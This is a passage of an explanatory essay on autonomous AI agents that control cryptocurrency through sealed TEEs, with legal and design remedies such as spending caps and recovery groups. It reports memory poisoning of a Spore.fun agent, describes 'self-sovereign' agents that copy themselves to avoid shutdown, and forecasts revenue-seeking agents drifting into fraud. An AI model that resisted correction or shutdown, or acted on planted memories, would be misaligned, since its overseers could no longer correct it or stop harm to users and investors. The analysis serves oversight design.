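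Flashbots replied that the findings did not apply to its products and required no changes, since they fell within its existing threat model. The researchers had tested a laboratory copy of BuilderNet, Flashbots' system for assembling Ethereum blocks, and Flashbots said that the copy did not represent the security of the live version. A post on its forum, *TEEs Are The Worst They'll Ever Be*, explains the reasoning in more detail. It says that current TEEs were never meant to withstand physical access, and that most people who deploy them know this and therefore use cloud data centres, where few people can touch the machines. The post attributes the hardware's shortcomings to weak demand for security, because chipmakers' customers will not give up more than a few percent of performance for it, and argues that much better TEEs are possible. Miller gave feedback on the post, but the argument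 is not his.

The people around tee_hee_he almost certainly knew about this weakness. In October 2024, the month of the launch, Flashbots' *Zero Trust Execution Environments* had already stated that TEEs on the market "simply do not offer sufficient security guarantees". Miller had also co-authored a 2024 study of SGX failures, which *VET Your Agent* cites.

Relying on data centres also means that followers need to know where an agent's machine is, which an ordinary attestation does not show. The MEV Letter credits *Proof of Cloud*, a paper proposing a remedy, to Miller and six others. Flashbots describes the proposal as combining trust in the chip's manufacturer with trust in the data centre's operator. Followers would have to trust both companies, but they could at least rule out a server in the developer's own office. The MEV Letter also links to a post by Miller about the 2025 research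 without quoting it, and no other statement of his on those findings has surfaced.

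## Agents that control money

The tee_hee_he team wanted to keep people out of the agent's wallet partly for security and partly because of a theory of property. In the launch text on Nous Research's website, they compared an agent's memory, model and control loop to a body, and its accounts to belongings. They wrote that "true property is defined by what one can independently defend." By that definition, an agent owns the money in its wallet if it alone holds the private key. It might then pay for its own server and keep running without anyone's support.

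The definition confuses control with ownership. A thief who copies a private key and moves the money to a new wallet can defend that money but doesn't own it, while a child can own an inheritance that a trustee controls. *How to Count AIs* (2026), a legal paper on liability, notes that AI agents have no distinct legal identity. This means tee_hee_he did not own the ether in its wallet.

According to Hu and colleagues, Ayrey considered a more conventional arrangement for Truth Terminal, in which a charitable trust would hold the bot's assets and a board of trustees would guide its development. That would have given the money clear legal owners, but only by putting people in charge of it, which the tee_hee_he team was trying to avoid.

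The team also doubted that AI agents naturally belong in cryptocurrency. They thought it only seemed that way because a program can take over a private key more easily than an account with a password and a recovery address. They argued that an agent needs somewhere to keep a secret and compute with it, which most blockchains cannot offer because their contents are public. With the attested logins that the team proposed for X, agents could also hold accounts at Stripe, a payments company. Allen and colleagues see more promise in cryptocurrency because anyone can open a wallet and move funds without identification. But they say its supporters still have to show that it serves agents better than centralised payment systems.

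### Paying its own bills

Qu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Sovereign Agent*, examine what it would take for an agent to support itself. They define a self-sovereign agent as a persistent AI system that obtains and spends the resources it needs to keep running, and that acts online without continuing human participation. Such an agent would work without supervision, manage its own funds, copy itself to new machines so that no single party could easily shut it down, and change its methods when conditions changed. It becomes self-funding when its expected revenue covers its costs:

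E[R] ≥ C_inf + C_tool + C_cloud + C_tx + C_retry

R is revenue over some period, and the costs are for model calls, outside tools, servers, transaction fees and failed attempts. Qu and colleagues cite a report of an agent that published more than 2,000 blog posts and earned about $200 in a week. They also cite a model that costs about a dollar an hour to run, or $168 for a week of continuous use. An agent with that income and that model would have had about $32 left for its other costs.

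tee_hee_he had a wallet, but the launch text mentions no income and no payments for its server or model. Hu and colleagues nevertheless write that it demonstrated "economic self-sustainability". That seems to be as wrong as their claim that it ran on ElizaOS: Phala's page links to the project's own code and to a repository called nousflash, but not to ElizaOS. Spore.fun, which did use ElizaOS and funded its agents through tokens, fits the description much better.

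Qu and colleagues warn that an agent rewarded for revenue may drift towards crime, even if its developer had harmless intentions, because spam or phishing may earn more than honest work. It could also hire people for physical tasks through sites such as RentaHuman. They expect safety training to reduce this risk but not remove it. The warning is a forecast, since their examples of spam and phishing come from people misusing language models, not from agents that turned to crime on their own. If an agent did so, somebody would badly want a way to shut it down.

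### Keeping out the repairer

Hu and colleagues interviewed 13 people who work on such agents about this problem, for 60 to 90 minutes each, and analysed ten recorded talks and panels. Miller appeared on one panel, *Infra for Agentic Apps*, but the interviewees are anonymous and nothing connects their remarks to him. Most interviewees were developers or industry figures, and many were recruited through other participants, so the study is better evidence of what builders believe than of how agents behave.

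Trust was the interviewees' main reason for building these agents. One said that people trust a token more when an agent holds the private keys, because no human can suddenly sell everything. But language models make mistakes, and strangers can mislead them. Another interviewee recalled that people spammed a Spore.fun agent's feed with posts about "Betty's token" until the agent's memory listed the token as its own.

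An operator with access could delete the false memory, but a sealed TEE prevents this. The study's central dilemma is that the hardware that stops a dishonest operator from rewriting the agent's memory also stops an honest one from correcting it. Developers can build in an off switch, but Hu and colleagues argue that this defeats the purpose by restoring the human control that the TEE removed.

They go too far, however, when they write that deployers cannot shut such agents down at all. A TEE needs outside power, so the tee_hee_he team could always have unplugged their machine. One interviewee said that most agents fail when they lose their data feeds or API access. Another raised the harder problem of proving that an agent has stopped for good and that no copy will start up elsewhere.

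Spore.fun did have an off switch. The server stopped running an agent if the market value of its token fell for two weeks. This would get rid of unpopular agents, but an agent that made good money from fraud could keep running indefinitely.

One interviewee said their team had not launched the coin associated with their agent, but "we control its liveliness, so legally we remain responsible for whatever it does." This is a developer's opinion, not a court's. If it were right, a team might escape responsibility by giving up the power to stop its agent, and it would be strange for the law to reward that.

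### A million dollars and a misread message

Suppose an agent holds $1 million in cryptocurrency and uses it to pay suppliers. It misreads a message, mistakes a stranger for a supplier and sends him $20,000 every half hour. Somebody notices six hours later, after twelve payments.

| Arrangement | Paid to the stranger | What happens to the rest |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary operator | $240,000 | The operator moves $760,000 to safety |
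| Sealed TEE, unplugged | $240,000 | $760,000 may be stuck permanently |
| TEE with a daily cap and delayed recovery, unplugged | $40,000 | People recover $960,000 after a week |

The ordinary operator stops the program and uses his own copy of the private key to move the remaining money to safety. He cannot reverse the payments, because blockchain transfers are final, so he has to persuade the stranger to return the money or sue for it. The operator could also have used his copy of the key to steal the whole million at any time.

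In the sealed case, only the agent controls its keys. *Agent Inheritance Protocol* (2026) calls such an agent "sovereign". If nobody intervenes, the wallet will be empty within 25 hours. Unplugging the machine stops the payments, but if the only copy of the key was in its memory, nobody can ever spend the remaining $760,000. Cutting off the language model is safer, because the program keeps the key while it waits, but the agent may read the same message and repeat its mistake when service resumes. Sending the agent a correction might work, but if it accepts corrections from anyone, a thief could easily use one to take the money.

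For the third arrangement, *Agent-to-Agent Finance* (2026) recommends spending caps, lists of approved recipients, human approval for large payments and emergency revocation. These rules should be enforced as close to the wallet as possible, so that they hold even if the agent's software misbehaves. On Ethereum, a smart contract, which is a program on the blockchain, can hold the money and enforce the rules. In the example, the contract caps spending at $50,000 a day and lets a group of people reclaim the money seven days after they ask for it. The contract allows the agent's first two payments and blocks the third.

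The recovery rule makes it safe to unplug the machine, because the money no longer depends on a key inside it. If nobody can reach the machine, the agent keeps paying $40,000 a day, and the stranger has $320,000 by the time the group takes over, more than he got under the ordinary operator. Without the cap, the wallet would be empty on the second day, before the group could recover anything. A list of approved recipients would have blocked the stranger, but it would not have prevented a mix-up between two genuine suppliers.

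These limits ease the dilemma, though people must now trust the recovery group. Its members could steal the money, but only by asking for it publicly and waiting a week, which gives investors a chance to withdraw if the contract allows it.

Liability for the loss depends less on the hardware. If the million belonged to the operator, he bears the loss, but if it belonged to investors, they would probably sue him under any of the three arrangements. Qu and colleagues note that liability for AI software currently falls on developers, deployers or operators. In 2025, for example, a federal judge in Florida let a product liability case proceed against the developers of a chatbot after a teenager's suicide. The operator of a sealed agent could argue that he had no way to stop it, but he had chosen a design that nobody could correct. An operator who had set a cap could at least cite it as a precaution.

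*Toward Web 4.0* (2026) cites the legal scholar Baeyaert, who argues for holding people responsible under existing rules, such as those on defective products, instead of making AI systems legal persons. The paper treats as unresolved how liability should pass from a user to an agent, and from that agent to others it employs.

*How to Count AIs* proposes a new kind of company, the "A-corp", which would be liable for everything its agents did in its name, even if an agent exceeded its authority. Its owners' personal assets would be protected, as in an ordinary corporation. If the A-corp had only the million, its creditors could claim only what was left of it.

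Qu and colleagues worry that full legal personhood would shield the people behind an agent from liability. They would let courts freeze or seize the agent's funds and also hold liable anyone who enabled or profited from the agent. But they note that nobody can disable a cryptographic wallet at the protocol level. A court could order the seizure of a sealed agent's money and find that nobody can carry it out, unless the agent has a recovery group that could do so.

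### Miller on reputation scores

People also need some way to judge an agent before they trust it with money, and reputation systems are a popular one. At Trustless Agent Day, a conference in Buenos Aires on 21 November 2025, Miller argued from the audience that these systems have tended to favour incumbents and to fail, according to Pan's recap of the event. He suggested that the only solution might be a TEE sandbox in which open-source agents assess the security of closed-source ones. Both the recap and its Chinese version, ChainFeeds' *Vitalik 谈 AI Agent*, paraphrase him.

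The idea is presumably to let a developer have an agent inspected without publishing it. Both sides could read the inspector's code beforehand, and the TEE would release only the verdict. The verdict would still be no more reliable than the inspector's tests.

The agenda for the Ethereum Foundation's *Trustless Agent Day* (2025) also lists a ten-minute talk by Miller, "Untrusted Agents Can Work Together with ERC-733". ERC-733 is a draft standard for combining TEEs with Ethereum. *ERC-TBA*, the forum post announcing the draft, names trustless agents as one use of the standard and describes a scale from Stage 0 to Stage 3 for judging how secure a system is.

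Two months earlier, Miller had appeared for nearly two hours on the Blackbox Podcast episode "Your AI is Weak, Until You Add Zero Trust." No transcript has been found of the episode or of the panel that Hu and colleagues studied, so it is unclear whether he discussed reputation scores in either.

ERC-8004, another proposed Ethereum standard (De Rossi, Crapis and Ellis, 2025), allows both reputation scores and attestation. It would use three public registries. One gives each agent an identity, another handles feedback from its clients, and the third records independent checks of its work, including TEE attestations. Under the proposal, evidence should be stronger for high-stakes tasks, such as medical diagnosis, than for low-stakes ones, such as ordering pizza.

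In a later version, Ethereum's *ERC 8004*, the identity is a token, and whoever owns the token owns the agent and can transfer it. Feedback is attached to that identity, so someone could buy an agent with an excellent record and replace its software. Attestation could expose the switch, since the new program would have a different hash.

The first two registries went live on Ethereum on 29 January 2026. In *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026) examined records up to 13 May on Ethereum and two other blockchains, BNB Smart Chain and Base. They counted more than 170,000 registered agents, but only 3 to 15 percent, depending on the blockchain, had a valid registration file and at least one live service. They flagged 73.5 percent of reviewers on Ethereum and 90.6 percent on Base as coordinated fakes. Without those reviewers, 15.8 percent of rated agents on Ethereum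 and 86.8 percent on Base would have had no valid feedback.

Posting a review on Ethereum cost a median of 5.5 cents, so a thousand fake ones would cost about $55, very little to spend on deceiving someone with a million dollars. Xiong and colleagues also found that more than 98 percent of feedback records contained neither a declared payment proof nor a link to a task. *AgentValve* (2026), a proposal for limiting the influence of fake identities, highlights this finding.

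These results support Miller's claim that reputation systems fail, but not his claim that they favour incumbents, since a newcomer could buy an impressive record for a few dollars. They also don't show that attestation works better in practice, because the registry for independent checks was not yet running on any of the three blockchains. Attestation would not have saved the million dollars, because the agent that misread the message was running the program it was supposed to run. Honest reviews from earlier clients might have warned people that the agent was error-prone.

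### Agents that spend through their users' accounts

A consumer agent that shops through its user's connected accounts handles money in almost the opposite way to tee_hee_he. The user still owns the money and the accounts, and can normally disconnect the agent at any time. If the agent buys the wrong thing with a connected card, the user can ask the shop for a refund or dispute the charge with the bank. Neither option helps much with a blockchain transfer to a stranger. This arrangement is closer to the limited account access that Miller and his co-authors described in *DelegaTEE* in 2018 than to the full takeover of 2024. *DelegaTEE* used a TEE to enforce the limits. Without something similar, the user has to trust the company that runs the agent to respect them. The user needs to be able to step in when the agent gets something wrong, so giving the agent exclusive control would be a defect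 in such a product.
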